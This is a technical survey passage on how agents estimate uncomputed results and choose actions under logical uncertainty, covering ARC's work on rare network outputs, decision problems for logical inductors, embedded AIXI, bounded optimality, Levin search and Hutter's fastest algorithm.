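A program could satisfy this equation without doing anything else sensible, by returning its present estimate whenever it recognised a question about its own later estimate. Christiano and colleagues therefore looked for an external test, which they call accuracy. It requires the estimator's errors over a known distribution of problems to be uncorrelated with each predictor on a chosen list. Kosoy's condition on errors is similar but covers everything a feasible program can compute.

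Even a short list causes trouble, because the estimator has to merge the arguments behind the predictors. Christiano and colleagues study the average product of several normally distributed quantities with mean zero. For four quantities, it is a sum of three terms,

C₁₂C₃₄ + C₁₃C₂₄ + C₁₄C₂₃,

where C₁₂ is the covariance of the first two, and so on. For 20 quantities there are 654,729,075 terms. An argument may give a quick way to add up some of them. Suppose two arguments each cover 100 terms. If they have no terms in common, the estimator should add their results. If they cover the same terms, it should give each result a weight of 1/2. With an overlap of 50 terms, the best weights are 100/(100 + 50) = 2/3 each. But Christiano and colleagues prove that finding the overlap can be as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical puzzle, a task for which nobody expects a polynomial-time method.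 This rules out merging by weighted sums in general, and they conjecture that no other efficient method works either.

An accurate estimator can also give impossible estimates. The permanent of a matrix is a sum of products like the determinant, but without the minus signs, so it is positive if every entry is positive. Yet an accurate estimator that combines three simple predictors sometimes gives a negative value for such a matrix. Christiano and colleagues concluded that accuracy was probably not the right way to make their principle precise, and left open what the right way would be.

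### Estimating a network's output from its weights

The 2022 paper came from the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI systems safe. The centre wants to estimate how often a neural network would do something disastrous, even if the event is too rare to appear in tests. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared methods for this on small language models. Extrapolating from the network's internal activity did better than plain random sampling, but searching for inputs that produce the rare output did better still.

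In 2025 the researchers adopted a more concrete goal, which the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* calls the matching sampling principle. Running a network on 1/ε² random inputs gives an estimate of its average output whose squared error is typically ε² times the output's variance. According to the principle, some estimator can do at least as well in about the same time by analyzing the network's structure, given a short explanation of that structure. For example, if a disaster requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million, sampling would need about 10^18 runs to detect it, while estimating the three probabilities separately and multiplying them would need about 3 million.

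The principle is not fully formal, because the centre has not defined reasoning from structure, but its researchers have firm views about particular cases. For example, if an estimator has no explanation of a network, checks 100 of the network's 2^n inputs and finds that they all give the output 1, they hold that it may count those 100 inputs but must not assume that the others are similar.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) achieves the goal for one kind of network. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) passes numbers through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and then applies a simple function, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. The weights are random but known, and the task is to estimate that particular network's average output over normally distributed inputs.

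A single ReLU unit illustrates how to estimate an average output without sampling. Suppose the unit computes 3x₁ + 4x₂ before applying ReLU, where x₁ and x₂ are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The sum is normal with mean 0 and variance 9 + 16 = 25, so its average after ReLU is 5/√(2π) ≈ 1.99. An average over 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.3.

In later layers the inputs are no longer exactly normal, and units that share inputs are correlated. Wu and colleagues summarise the joint distribution by its cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants measure departures from a normal distribution, for which they are all zero. The algorithm computes each layer's cumulants up to some order K from those of the previous layer and mostly treats the rest as zero, which is a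 form of the presumption of independence. There is a simple, exact formula for how weighted sums change cumulants. For functions such as ReLU, the algorithm uses a polynomial approximation. It also has to handle powers of each unit's output separately, because a unit's correlation with itself does not shrink as the network gets wider. When Wu and colleagues removed this separate handling and one other correction, the error stopped falling with width.

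They prove that, for a fixed number of layers, the algorithm reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n/ε², where n is the number of units in each layer. Random sampling takes time of order n²/ε² to reach the same error. The proof assumes that the activation function in each layer is a polynomial, which ReLU is not, and that ε² is at most of order 1/n². Like Kosoy's definition, the theorem is about average squared error over a distribution of problems. But it compares the algorithm only with random sampling, so it does not show that the algorithm is the best possible.

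The experiments used ReLU networks with up to 256 units per layer, and about 17 billion samples per network to establish the true averages. With 256 units per layer and the same number of arithmetic operations, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 on networks with two hidden layers, and by a factor of between 10 and 100 on networks with four. With eight hidden layers, the algorithm did worse than sampling once it tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. These comparisons count operations rather than time, and the current code spends most of its running time on steps that account for a small share of the operations.

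The advantage was especially clear for rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated the probability that a unit in the last hidden layer of a four-layer network would exceed 3, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. With that many samples, sampling does worse than guessing zero when the probability is below 1 in 5,695. The algorithm's typical error was still under 30 percent at probabilities a hundred times smaller, about 2 in a million.

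Trained networks are harder to estimate, because training creates dependencies between weights that the algorithm treats as independent. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to copy a random one, the method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because the method's guarantees cover only random weights. They still conjecture that reasoning from structure can match any other method of estimation, given a record of how training produced the weights. If so, one could estimate how often one chess-playing network would beat another without running any games.

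The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, where training supplies the later steps. The researchers had reported partial progress in 2025 on networks with one very wide hidden layer and a trained output layer. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists what is still missing for larger systems, including tools that turn the structure learned in training into advice for an estimator, and a way to handle real inputs such as the questions people ask ChatGPT. Random networks do not test the part of the principle about explanations because, as ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* points out, they have no learned structure to explain.

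## Can an agent act on probabilities about its own unfinished computations?

To act on an estimate of an uncomputed result, an agent also needs a decision rule. The natural choice is the rule from ordinary decision theory, which is to use a logical inductor's probabilities to calculate the expected utility of each option and choose the option with the highest. This works when the agent chooses between a payoff equal to a remote binary digit of pi and a sure payoff of 0.6. Once the inductor has learned to assign a probability of about 1/2 to an unpredictable digit being 1, the agent takes the 0.6.

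The digit has the same value whatever the agent does, but in most decisions the reward depends on the action, and the action is itself the result of a computation that the agent has not finished. If the agent is a program, "this program takes the first option today" is a mathematical sentence, and a logical inductor assigns it a probability as it does to any other. To compare two actions, the agent needs the expected reward given each, even though it will take only one of them.

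### Five dollars or ten

In *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, Demski and Garrabrant discuss a choice between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. The agent cares only about money, so it should take the 10. Suppose it has already worked out that it will. The probability that it takes the 5 is then zero, and the usual formula for conditional probability gives

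P(reward is 5 | takes the 5) = P(reward is 5 and takes the 5) / P(takes the 5) = 0/0.

Replacing the zero with a small number does not help much. If "takes the 10" has a price of 0.001, then "takes the 10 and gets 10 dollars" should have a price between 0 and 0.001. An error of 0.001 in the second price can move the conditional probability from 0 to 1.

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) shows that such errors can last forever. Its agent takes the 5 if the inductor's expected reward is higher given the 5 than given the 10, and otherwise takes the 10. For at least one logical inductor, this agent ends up taking the 5 every time.

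The construction gives most of the market's money to a single trader that makes conditional bets. A conditional bet has no effect if its condition is false, and a trader can build one from ordinary shares. For example, to bet at a price of 0.4 that the agent gets 10 dollars given that it takes the 10, the trader buys one share of "the agent takes the 10 and gets 10 dollars" and sells 0.4 of a share of "the agent takes the 10". If the agent takes the 5, both kinds of share are worth nothing.

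The rich trader uses such bets to keep the expected reward for taking the 5 at about 5 dollars, which is correct, and the expected reward for taking the 10 at about 0, which is wrong. The agent therefore takes the 5. The trader loses nothing on its accurate bets about the 5, and its false bets about the 10 never take effect, so it can do the same the next day. Other traders may price the 10 correctly, but they don't have enough money to move the price, and they earn nothing from being right.

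When its estimate for an action is too low, the agent avoids the action and so doesn't make the observation that would correct the estimate. Estimates that are too high do get corrected, because the agent takes the action and the bets on it are settled.

A comment on Garrabrant's post proposes a fix for this problem. If the inductor's prices respect "and", "or" and "not" every day, and everything already proved has a price of 1, the agent can use the easy proof that taking the 10 yields 10 dollars. But the fix does not help when the agent cannot prove what its actions lead to, which is mainly when it needs probabilities. Another comment asks whether the rich trader is a realistic worry. The reply is that a logical inductor's behaviour is hard to analyse precisely, so researchers often have to study worst cases.

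Proofs can also mislead an agent about its own actions. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that takes the 10 unless it finds a proof that taking the 5 leads to a higher reward. Let S be the statement "if the agent takes the 5 it gets 5, and if it takes the 10 it gets 0". If S has a proof, the agent will find it and take the 5, so the first half of S is true. The second half is also true, because the agent does not take the 10, and in classical logic a false condition implies anything. A proof of S would therefore make S true. By Löb's theorem, if it is provable that a proof of a statement would make it true, then the statement is also provable. So S has a proof, and an agent that searches for long enough finds it and takes the 5.

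### An offer that defeats every deterministic optimiser

Oesterheld and colleagues describe a problem that leads to a contradiction even for an agent that knows everything. In their Simplified Adversarial Offer, one option pays 1/2 for certain. The other pays 1 if the agent's program picks the certain 1/2 in this problem, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a deterministic agent knows the value of both options and always picks the more valuable one. If it picks the sure 1/2, the gamble is worth 1, so it should have picked the gamble. If it picks the gamble, the gamble is worth 0, so it should have picked the sure 1/2. Both cases are contradictory, so no such agent exists.

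Without omniscience, the contradiction disappears, but the agent may still do badly. Let p be the inductor's price for the sentence "the agent picks the sure 1/2". An agent that values the gamble at p picks it whenever p is above 1/2. The sentence is therefore true exactly when its own price is 1/2 or less, and its price converges to 1/2 by Garrabrant and colleagues' theorem on such sentences. If the share of days on which the agent picks the sure option also converges, its limit is 1/2 by the calibration theorem. The agent then receives 1/2 on half the days and nothing on the others, for an average of 0.25, whereas always taking the sure option would have given it 0.5.

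Evidential decision theory avoids this loss. It values an action by the reward an agent should expect on learning that it has taken that action, and an agent that picks the gamble never gets a reward. But this theory relies on the same conditional probabilities that can go wrong in the choice between 5 and 10 dollars. Oesterheld and colleagues propose an agent that learns to take the sure 1/2 without using either kind of probability.

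Oesterheld and colleagues call the offer extreme and unrealistic, but chose it for its simplicity. They point out that games between rational players have similar features. For example, two AI systems might know each other's source code, and one might gain by making the other's prediction wrong.

### Forcing the agent to explore

A real machine is never certain of its own action, since its hardware might fail. Demski and Garrabrant explain why this kind of uncertainty is not enough. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left path and would take the right one only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Conditional on going right, it should expect to be broken and to suffer the bad consequences. It would therefore keep going left even if the right path were better.

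A more promising fix makes the agent try every action now and then. In Garrabrant's version, the agent takes the 5 whenever the price of "the agent takes the 5" falls below a small number ε, and takes the 10 whenever the price of "the agent takes the 10" falls below ε. Otherwise it compares expected rewards as before. If ε is 0.01, the price of "the agent takes the 5" cannot stay below 0.01, because the agent would then take the 5 every day and the price would be wrong. The agent ends up taking the 10 on about 99 percent of days, and no efficient trader can predict the exceptions. Conditional bets on both actions now take effect, so a trader that misprices the 10 loses money.

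One drawback is that the agent sometimes takes actions it has good reason to avoid. If ε is 0.001 and the agent makes 10,000 decisions, it may try a disastrous option about ten times.

Garrabrant considers another problem more serious. The consequences of an action may depend on whether the agent takes it because it looks best or because the exploration rule forces it to. He gives an example based on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor rewards people according to what it expects them to choose. The agent keeps the bill it takes and also receives 100 dollars times the price of "the agent takes the 5". That price is fixed before the agent acts and does not reflect when the agent will explore.

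| Price of "the agent takes the 5" | Total if it takes the 5 | Total if it takes the 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 104 | 109 |
| 0.01 | 6 | 11 |

At either price, the agent finds that taking the 10 yields 5 dollars more, so it learns to take the 10 almost always. The price then falls to about 0.01, and the agent ends up with 11 dollars a day. An agent that almost always took the 5 would get about 104 dollars a day.

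The same thing happens in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of similar ability that tries to copy the agent. The opponent cannot foresee a random defection, so the agent does better whenever it tries defecting. The agent learns to defect, the opponent learns to expect this, and both lose the benefits of cooperation. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character. The interviewer might not foresee a theft on a random impulse, which could then turn out well for the applicant, but would not hire someone disposed to steal.

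### Choices the agent would have made

Garrabrant's other obstacle remains even if the predictor can foresee exploration. Each day the agent sees a bit produced by a fair coin. A much more powerful predictor does not receive the bit until long afterwards, but it can determine what the agent would do on seeing either value. The agent again keeps the bill it takes. If the bit is 1, the agent also receives 100 dollars times the predictor's probability that the agent would have taken the 5-dollar bill on seeing a 0.

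The agent takes the 10 whichever digit it sees. If it sees a 1, it can no longer affect what it would have done on seeing a 0, and if it sees a 0, it will get no bonus. The predictor foresees this and pays no bonus, so the agent gets 10 dollars every day. The policy "take the 5 on a 0 and the 10 on a 1" would yield 5 dollars on half the days and 110 on the other half, an average of 57.50.

The agent would therefore like to commit to that policy before seeing the bit, which means it would prefer to replace its own decision procedure. Garrabrant regards this as a bad sign for any decision theory. He also considers the situation common, because it arises whenever someone has a secret to keep. A person who refuses to answer certain questions even when they have nothing to hide suffers a small social penalty, but their refusal then reveals nothing when they do have a secret.

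An ordinary Bayesian agent can solve the problem with updateless decision theory. Even after seeing the bit, it follows the policy that looks best according to the probabilities it started with. A logical inductor has no good equivalent, because it has no fixed starting distribution over all the possibilities. Its early prices come with no guarantee, and on day 1 it has not yet priced most of the sentences that will matter later. If the bit is the parity of a remote digit of pi and the agent has just calculated it, then to act updatelessly the agent would need the probabilities it had before the calculation, including probabilities about consequences it had not yet considered. Demski and Garrabrant argue more generally that an agent in a large world must be able to think of new possibilities, so its earlier self cannot know enough to make all its decisions.

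### The case against requiring randomness

The exploration rule relies on choices that the market cannot predict. An agent could also use random numbers that are independent of its environment. Oesterheld and colleagues note that randomising makes low regret possible in the Simplified Adversarial Offer, where a predictable agent always has high regret because the option it rejects is worth 1/2 more than the one it picks. They also agree that it would let an agent maximise expected utility with a logical inductor's probabilities, but they don't think a theory of rationality should require it.

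The first of their two reasons is that a theory of choice should assume as little as possible about the problem. They concede that artificial agents can nearly always randomise in practice, since an adversary would need to know the machine's exact state and any random inputs as well as the source code. But they find it odd for a theory of learning to depend on this.

Their other reason is that an agent that randomises to minimise regret may also minimise its reward. In another variant of Newcomb's problem, let p be the probability that the agent picks option A. Option A is worth 1/4 + p/2, and option B is always worth p/4 more. The agent's average reward is

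1/4 + p/2 + (1 − p) × p/4,

which rises from 1/4 when p is 0 to 3/4 when p is 1. Its regret, the value of always having B minus this average, is p²/4. This also rises with p, from 0 to 1/4. To minimise regret, the agent has to pick B every time and collect 1/4, when it could have collected 3/4 by always picking A.

The example is a strong objection to using regret as a standard when the environment responds to the agent's probabilities, but it does not show that randomising is itself a mistake. An agent could randomise only to collect data about its options. The exploration rule does this, and it fails in the prediction problem for a different reason: random actions provide data only about random actions.

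### Treating the environment as a function of the policy

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) presents two ideas as promising, one of which is to choose a whole policy instead of a single action. Asymptotic decision theory, developed in late 2016, combines this idea with a logical inductor and needs no exploration. The agent considers a list of functions called embedders. Each embedder takes a policy and returns a reward, so it is a hypothesis about how the reward depends on the policy. The agent can estimate what "always take the 5" would earn without ever taking the 5. Bets on the result are settled because the embedder is a program that can run on any policy.

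On each day the agent goes through three steps:

1. It puts itself into each embedder and discards the embedder if the expected reward differs from the reward it expects in reality by more than a small margin.
2. For each remaining embedder, it finds the policy with the highest expected reward and picks the embedder that promises the most.
3. It does what the best policy for that embedder recommends.

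If the promised reward does not arrive, the embedder is likely to fail the first step in future. The margin shrinks over time, so the test becomes stricter.

This method can solve the problem in which the agent receives 100 dollars times the price of "the agent takes the 5". Suppose the list contains an embedder that uses the policy for both the action and the prediction. "Always take the 5" then has an expected reward of about 105, and "always take the 10" about 10, so the agent takes the 5.

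The method requires a finite list of embedders. With an infinite list, an agent that gets a shock each time it presses a button could keep pressing it forever, because some embedder always predicts that the next press will start a run of rewards. The method also treats each decision separately, so it does not handle plans that need several steps. And it does not solve the problem with the coin, because the agent has already seen the bit when it chooses.

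Treating the environment as a function can also go wrong. Suppose a predictor forecasts which of two boxes the agent will take and puts $1,000 in the other. One box is shiny, which makes it worth an extra $10. The embedder treats the forecast as independent of the policy it receives, so the box the agent is not expected to take always looks better. The agent ends up taking each box about half the time and gets about $5 a round. Against the same forecasts, always taking the same box would have earned about $500, whichever box it was. A simpler game refutes a theorem in the original paper on asymptotic decision theory. The theorem says that an agent choosing the best policy for an embedder does at least as well as every policy on its list. In the game, the agent has two possible moves and earns 1 if its move matches that of an opponent who uses the same probabilities. Always making the same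 move earns 1, whichever move it is. The paper's agent mixes policies that look equally good, so it makes each move half the time, matches the opponent half the time, and earns 0.5 on average.

*When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* recovers a guarantee of this sort under extra conditions. One of them is a further test for embedders. For any embedder that the agent has a real chance of picking, the reward from putting an action into the embedder must nearly equal the reward the agent expects given that it takes that action. The guarantee therefore covers the cases where these two ways of evaluating an action do not conflict.

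### Is probability the wrong tool?

The repairs so far keep the inductor's probabilities and change how the agent uses them. A more radical view is that an agent should not have probabilities for facts that its own choice controls. An agent's decision determines its program's output and every mathematical fact that depends on that output. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, the chance that the gamble pays 1 depends on what the agent does with its estimate of that chance. On this view, any correct definition of such probabilities would have to refer to the decisions they are used to make, so agents need some other concept, though nobody has proposed a convincing one.

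The reply is that decision theory never needed probabilities for the agent's own choice. Savage derived probabilities from an agent's preferences, but only for facts that help determine the outcome and do not depend on the choice, such as a remote digit of pi. His derivation therefore does not cover the agent's own output. The agent should compare whole strategies and use probabilities only for facts that do not depend on its choice. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, "always take the sure option" yields 1/2 and "always take the gamble" yields 0, so the agent can decide without using a probability for its own choice, though it may have one.

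Randomised strategies pose a technical difficulty for Savage's theorem, which applies to options that give one definite outcome in each state of the world. If we count the random device as part of the world, the theorem yields probabilities for the device's results, but not necessarily the intended ones.

The reply works when someone has written down how the reward depends on the strategy. Demski and Garrabrant point out that we can do this for a textbook problem because we look at it from outside and leave the agent unspecified. An agent inside the world cannot observe that relationship, since it sees only the results of the strategy it has. It has to form beliefs about the relationship, and asymptotic decision theory shows how hard it is to test them. The more radical view is therefore right that the probability an agent assigns to its own action is a poor guide to choice, but an agent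 that gives up those probabilities still faces the harder problem of learning how its reward depends on its strategy.

### Agents that predict their own actions

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) returns to these questions with idealised agents that are not limited in computing power. Each agent's hypotheses describe a whole "universe", including the agent itself. The agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations, and treats each action as evidence about which universe it is in. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, it can reason that the copy will make the same choice, and so cooperate, whereas Garrabrant's exploring agent learns to defect against an opponent that tries to copy it.

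Meulemans and colleagues also have to avoid dividing by zero when an action has probability zero. They assume a "grain of uncertainty", which means that every finite history has a probability above zero. Including one hypothesis in which everything happens at random is enough to satisfy this assumption. The conditional probabilities are then well defined, but not necessarily sensible. Suppose an agent has only two hypotheses. In one, it always takes the 5 and gets 5 dollars. In the other, its actions are random and its reward is 0, 5 or 10 dollars with equal probability. Only the random hypothesis allows it to take the 10, so its expected reward for taking the 10 is 5 dollars. Its expected reward for taking the 5 is the same, so it has no reason to prefer the 10.

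They prove that if the true universe is among the agent's hypotheses, its predictions converge to the truth for the actions it actually takes. Their general result about repeated games is that such agents approach a state in which each does what is best according to its own beliefs. Those beliefs can still be wrong about actions that nobody takes, and the agents do what is objectively best only under further conditions.

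An agent's own program is often too complex to be among its hypotheses. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines this problem in a variant of AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal agent that considers every computable environment. Ordinary AIXI treats itself as outside the environment. The variant, joint AIXI, uses one distribution to predict both its actions and its observations, but its actions are harder to compute than any hypothesis in that distribution.

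Wyeth and Hutter consider an environment that repeats each action back to the agent. They prove that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident that the next observation will match its action. If they rescale the predictions so that the probabilities add up to 1, the agent learns to predict every deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes. An imaginary adversary chooses the sequences that cause the failure, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself.

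## Can a program be proved to make the best use of limited computing time?

Estimating the value of each action takes an agent time, which the decision rules based on logical inductors do not take into account. One way to include it is to compare whole programs instead of single actions. A program that computes for too long acts too late and receives less reward, so its total reward already reflects the time it spends computing. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) bases a definition of rationality on this comparison.

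### Four standards for a chess player

They distinguish four standards of rationality, which can be illustrated by a chess program playing under tournament rules. Perfect rationality means always taking the action with the highest expected utility, given what the agent has observed. No real program can do this in chess, because choosing a move takes time. Calculative rationality means eventually finding the action that was best when the thinking began. A program that searches every line of play to the end is calculatively rational, but it may take 10^50 times too long and so lose on time.

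Metalevel rationality means choosing the best combination of thinking and action for each decision. I. J. Good described it in 1971 as maximising expected utility "taking into account deliberation costs". In a chess program, a supervising component would choose which lines of play to examine in the time available. The ideal selection is the one that leads to the best move, but finding that selection is often harder than finding a good move directly. Simple approximations, such as rules that limit how far ahead the program looks, work well in practice, but there is no reason to think they are the best available.

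The fourth standard, bounded optimality, applies to the program as a whole. Let V(l, M, E) be the utility of everything that happens when program l runs on machine M in environment E. A program l* is bounded optimal if

V(l*, M, E) ≥ V(l, M, E) for every program l that M can run.

If the designer does not know which environment the program will face, V is an average over the possible environments, weighted by probability. The utility function belongs to the designer, so the program does not have to contain or reason about it.

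Some program always meets this standard. Russell (2017) points out in *Defining Intelligence* that a finite machine can run only finitely many programs, so at least one does at least as well as all the others. A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory has 2^26 bits, or about 67 million, and can hold 2^(2^26) different programs. Only a small fraction of these play legal chess. At least one has the best expected score against a given population of grandmasters, though Russell and Subramanian do not say which.

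### Where thinking about thinking ends

Metalevel rationality is also subject to the regress that threatens any attempt to account for the time and effort of thinking. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* gives the example of saving for retirement. The first decision is how much to save this year, the second is whether to use a rule of thumb or a detailed forecast to decide that, the third is how to choose between these methods, and so on. Each version of the problem is more complete than the last, but also harder. Some theorists look for a limit to the series, but the limit may have no acceptable solution. In a model by the economist Philippe Mongin, a solution exists only if the agent's method of deliberation gives the same action whatever the facts are.

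A bounded-optimal program does not have to solve any of these problems. It may contain a fixed rule, such as "move after two minutes", without any justification for it. The rule is acceptable if no other program on the same machine would do better overall. That depends only on the program, the machine and the environment, so it can be true even if nobody has worked it out. The program may also reason about its own reasoning, but only where this improves its total score.

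Limits on programs can change which behaviour is best. When two players with unlimited reasoning repeat the prisoner's dilemma for a known number of rounds, the only equilibrium is for both to defect throughout. Defecting is best in the last round, therefore also in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Abraham Neyman proved in 1985 that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if each player is instead a machine with limited memory, whose number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds.

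### Sorting letters before the next one arrives

Russell and Subramanian used an automatic mail sorter, a much simpler case than chess, to prove that a particular program is bounded optimal. The machine scans the postcode on each letter and must send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. It has a set of rules for reading postcodes, each with a known running time and a known probability of picking the correct bin, called its quality. A program is a list of rules that the machine runs in order. When the next letter arrives, the machine uses the answer from the highest-quality rule that has finished.

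If the deadline is known, the best program is the single most accurate rule that finishes in time. If there is instead a fixed penalty for each second, the best program is the single rule with the highest quality after subtracting the penalty for its running time. A longer list of rules can help only when the deadline is uncertain.

Suppose three rules have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds, and the deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in the next 10 seconds. The second rule finishes in time with a probability of 0.5, so its value is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Running the first rule and then the second gives

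0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25,

because the deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds half the time, and after 7 seconds 30 percent of the time. These two programs tie, and no other list does better. If the first rule had a quality of 0.3, running it before the second would raise the value to 0.30, which is more than any single rule can achieve.

There is always a best list that runs its rules in increasing order of quality, and Russell and Subramanian give an algorithm that finds such a list by extending the best shorter ones. With 40 rules that take 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 40 seconds, about a trillion lists follow this order, but the algorithm needs only on the order of a million steps.

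They then simulated a sorter with 40 neural networks as its rules, assuming that a network running for t seconds reads a postcode correctly with probability 1 − e^(−0.9t), which is 59 percent after one second and 93 percent after three. The sorter could also reject a letter. The best list and the best single network both reached their peak performance at about six letters a minute, where the list did about 7 percent better on the same hardware. The list's advantage grew when the letters arrived less regularly.

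The accuracy curve was an assumption, but the proof of optimality holds for any set of qualities and running times. A more important restriction is that the proof compares only lists of the given rules, so another kind of program might do better, such as one that examines the handwriting before choosing which network to run.

### One program for every deadline

Exact optimality depends on details of the machine and the deadline. Complexity theory avoids a similar problem by ignoring constant factors in running time, and Russell and Subramanian do the same for agents. Let n measure the complexity of an environment, let V*(l, M, n) be program l's lowest score in any environment of complexity n, and let kM be a version of M that is k times as fast. Program l is asymptotically bounded optimal if there are fixed numbers k and N such that

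V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n) for every program l′ and every n > N.

The program, run on a machine k times as fast, therefore does at least as well as any rival on the original machine once the environment is complex enough. The definition speeds up the machine instead of allowing more time because these programs control how long they compute. Algorithms that are optimal in the ordinary sense, such as the best sorting methods, are a special case.

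This tolerance makes it possible to build one program that suits any deadline. The designer finds the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then for 2 seconds, 4, 8 and so on, and the agent runs them one after another. Suppose the actual deadline is t seconds, and let T be the first deadline on the list that is at least t, so that T is less than 2t. The programs up to and including the one for T take at most

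1 + 2 + 4 + … + T < 2T < 4t seconds.

On a machine four times as fast, they have all finished by time t. The last of them is at least as good as anything a rival could have finished by then on the original machine. If the component programs are only asymptotically optimal, their own speed-up factors multiply the factor of 4.

With the three rules from the earlier example, the combined program runs nothing, then the first rule twice, then the third. This takes 11 seconds on the original machine and 2.75 on the fast one. If the deadline is again random within 10 seconds, the combined program's value on the fast machine is about 0.55, compared with 0.25 for the best program on the original machine and 0.58 for the best on the fast one. But on the original machine the third rule never finishes in time, so the combined program's value is only 0.16, below the best program's 0.25. An asymptotically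 optimal program can therefore be far from the best one for the machine the designer has.

The program also needs a way to determine when to stop computing and act. If there is a deadline, a signal that it has arrived is enough. If delay instead reduces the value of the result at a steady rate, the designer has to supply a target quality at which the program should stop.

### Running every program at once

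So far, someone has had to find a good program for each deadline. Universal search automates this step by trying every possible program. Leonid Levin published the original method in 1973 for problems whose answers are easy to check. For example, the factors of a large number are hard to find, but anyone can check them by multiplying them together.

Levin search runs all programs in parallel. A program of l bits gets a fraction 2^(−l) of the computing time, and the search checks each output and stops at the first correct answer. If some program of l bits would take time T to find and check the answer, Levin search takes at most

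2^l × T.

The factor 2^l depends on the program but not on the size of the number being factored. The running time therefore grows no faster than that of the best program as the numbers get larger, even if nobody has discovered it.

The constant can still make the method useless. A 100-bit program is only about as long as 12 characters of text, but 2^100 is about 1.3 × 10^30. If the program took a millionth of a second, the guaranteed time limit for Levin search would be about 4 × 10^16 years, roughly three million times the age of the universe. This is only an upper limit, however, and Hutter (2002) notes in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* that researchers have solved difficult machine learning problems with careful versions of Levin search.

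### The fastest algorithm, after a delay

Some problems have no quick check. Hutter's example is multiplying two n × n matrices, since he knew of no way to verify a product faster than the fast methods for computing it. His own algorithm, which first appeared in *An effective Procedure for Speeding up Algorithms* (2001), searches for proofs about programs instead of checking their answers. Given an exact specification of a problem, it runs three processes at once:

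1. With 10 percent of the computing time, it goes through all possible proofs in a formal system. Whenever a proof establishes that a program solves the problem within some time bound, it adds the program and the bound to a list.
2. With another 10 percent, it calculates these bounds for the current input and keeps track of the program with the lowest.
3. With the remaining 80 percent, it runs the program with the lowest bound so far for 1 step, then starts again with 2 steps, 4, 8 and so on. Each round uses the best program known at that point, and the first one to finish supplies the answer.

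Let p be any program that provably solves the problem, with a provable time bound t(x) for input x. Hutter proves that his algorithm takes at most

5 × t(x) + d × (time needed to calculate t(x)) + c,

where d and c depend on p but not on x. The factor of 5 arises because the repeated restarts can take up to four times the bound, and the third process has only 80 percent of the machine: 4 / 0.8 = 5. According to *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, Hutter later found that any factor above 1 is achievable.

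The theorem has to leave out programs without proofs. Manuel Blum showed in 1967 that some problems have no fastest program, only an endless series of longer and faster ones. Among provable programs, however, a fast program need not be much longer than the shortest one. If the input to Hutter's algorithm is the shortest program that provably solves a problem, the combination is longer by only a fixed number of instructions and meets the theorem's time bound. The formal system cannot prove that Hutter's algorithm is correct, because such a proof would establish the system's own consistency, which Gödel showed to be impossible.

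The constant c covers the time needed to find the proof about p. If that proof has b bits, Hutter's estimate of c is 40 × 2^(b+1) × b², apart from a further constant factor. A proof of 1,000 bits would fit into 125 characters, which is implausibly short for a proof about a fast matrix program. Even so, it gives

c ≈ 40 × 2^1001 × 1,000² ≈ 10^309 steps.

The standard method of multiplying matrices takes about 2n³ steps, so the theorem guarantees no improvement on it until the matrices have roughly 10^103 rows. The algorithm could save its progress through the proofs and do this work only once for all inputs, but no physical computer could finish it even once. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* remarks that constants above 2^500, or about 10^150, make no sense within this universe.

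### An agent that runs all short agents

An agent in an unknown environment cannot check whether an action is right, and it may have no exact specification from which to prove it. Hutter's ideal agent AIXI instead averages over all computable environments and takes the action with the highest expected reward, but no program can calculate this action. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) proposes a computable version, AIXItl, which competes with every program that is at most l bits long and takes at most t steps per action.

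In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, AIXItl runs a set of competing programs before each action. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the future reward, and AIXItl follows the program with the highest estimate. To prevent a program that always prints a huge number from controlling every decision, AIXItl admits only programs with a proof, up to some maximum length, that their estimates never exceed the reward they should expect under AIXI's average over environments. It finds these proofs before it first acts by checking every string of up to the maximum length.

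If proofs can have up to b bits, the preparation takes time of order b² × 2^b. Each action then takes time of order 2^l × t, so AIXItl needs far more time than any of the programs it is compared with.

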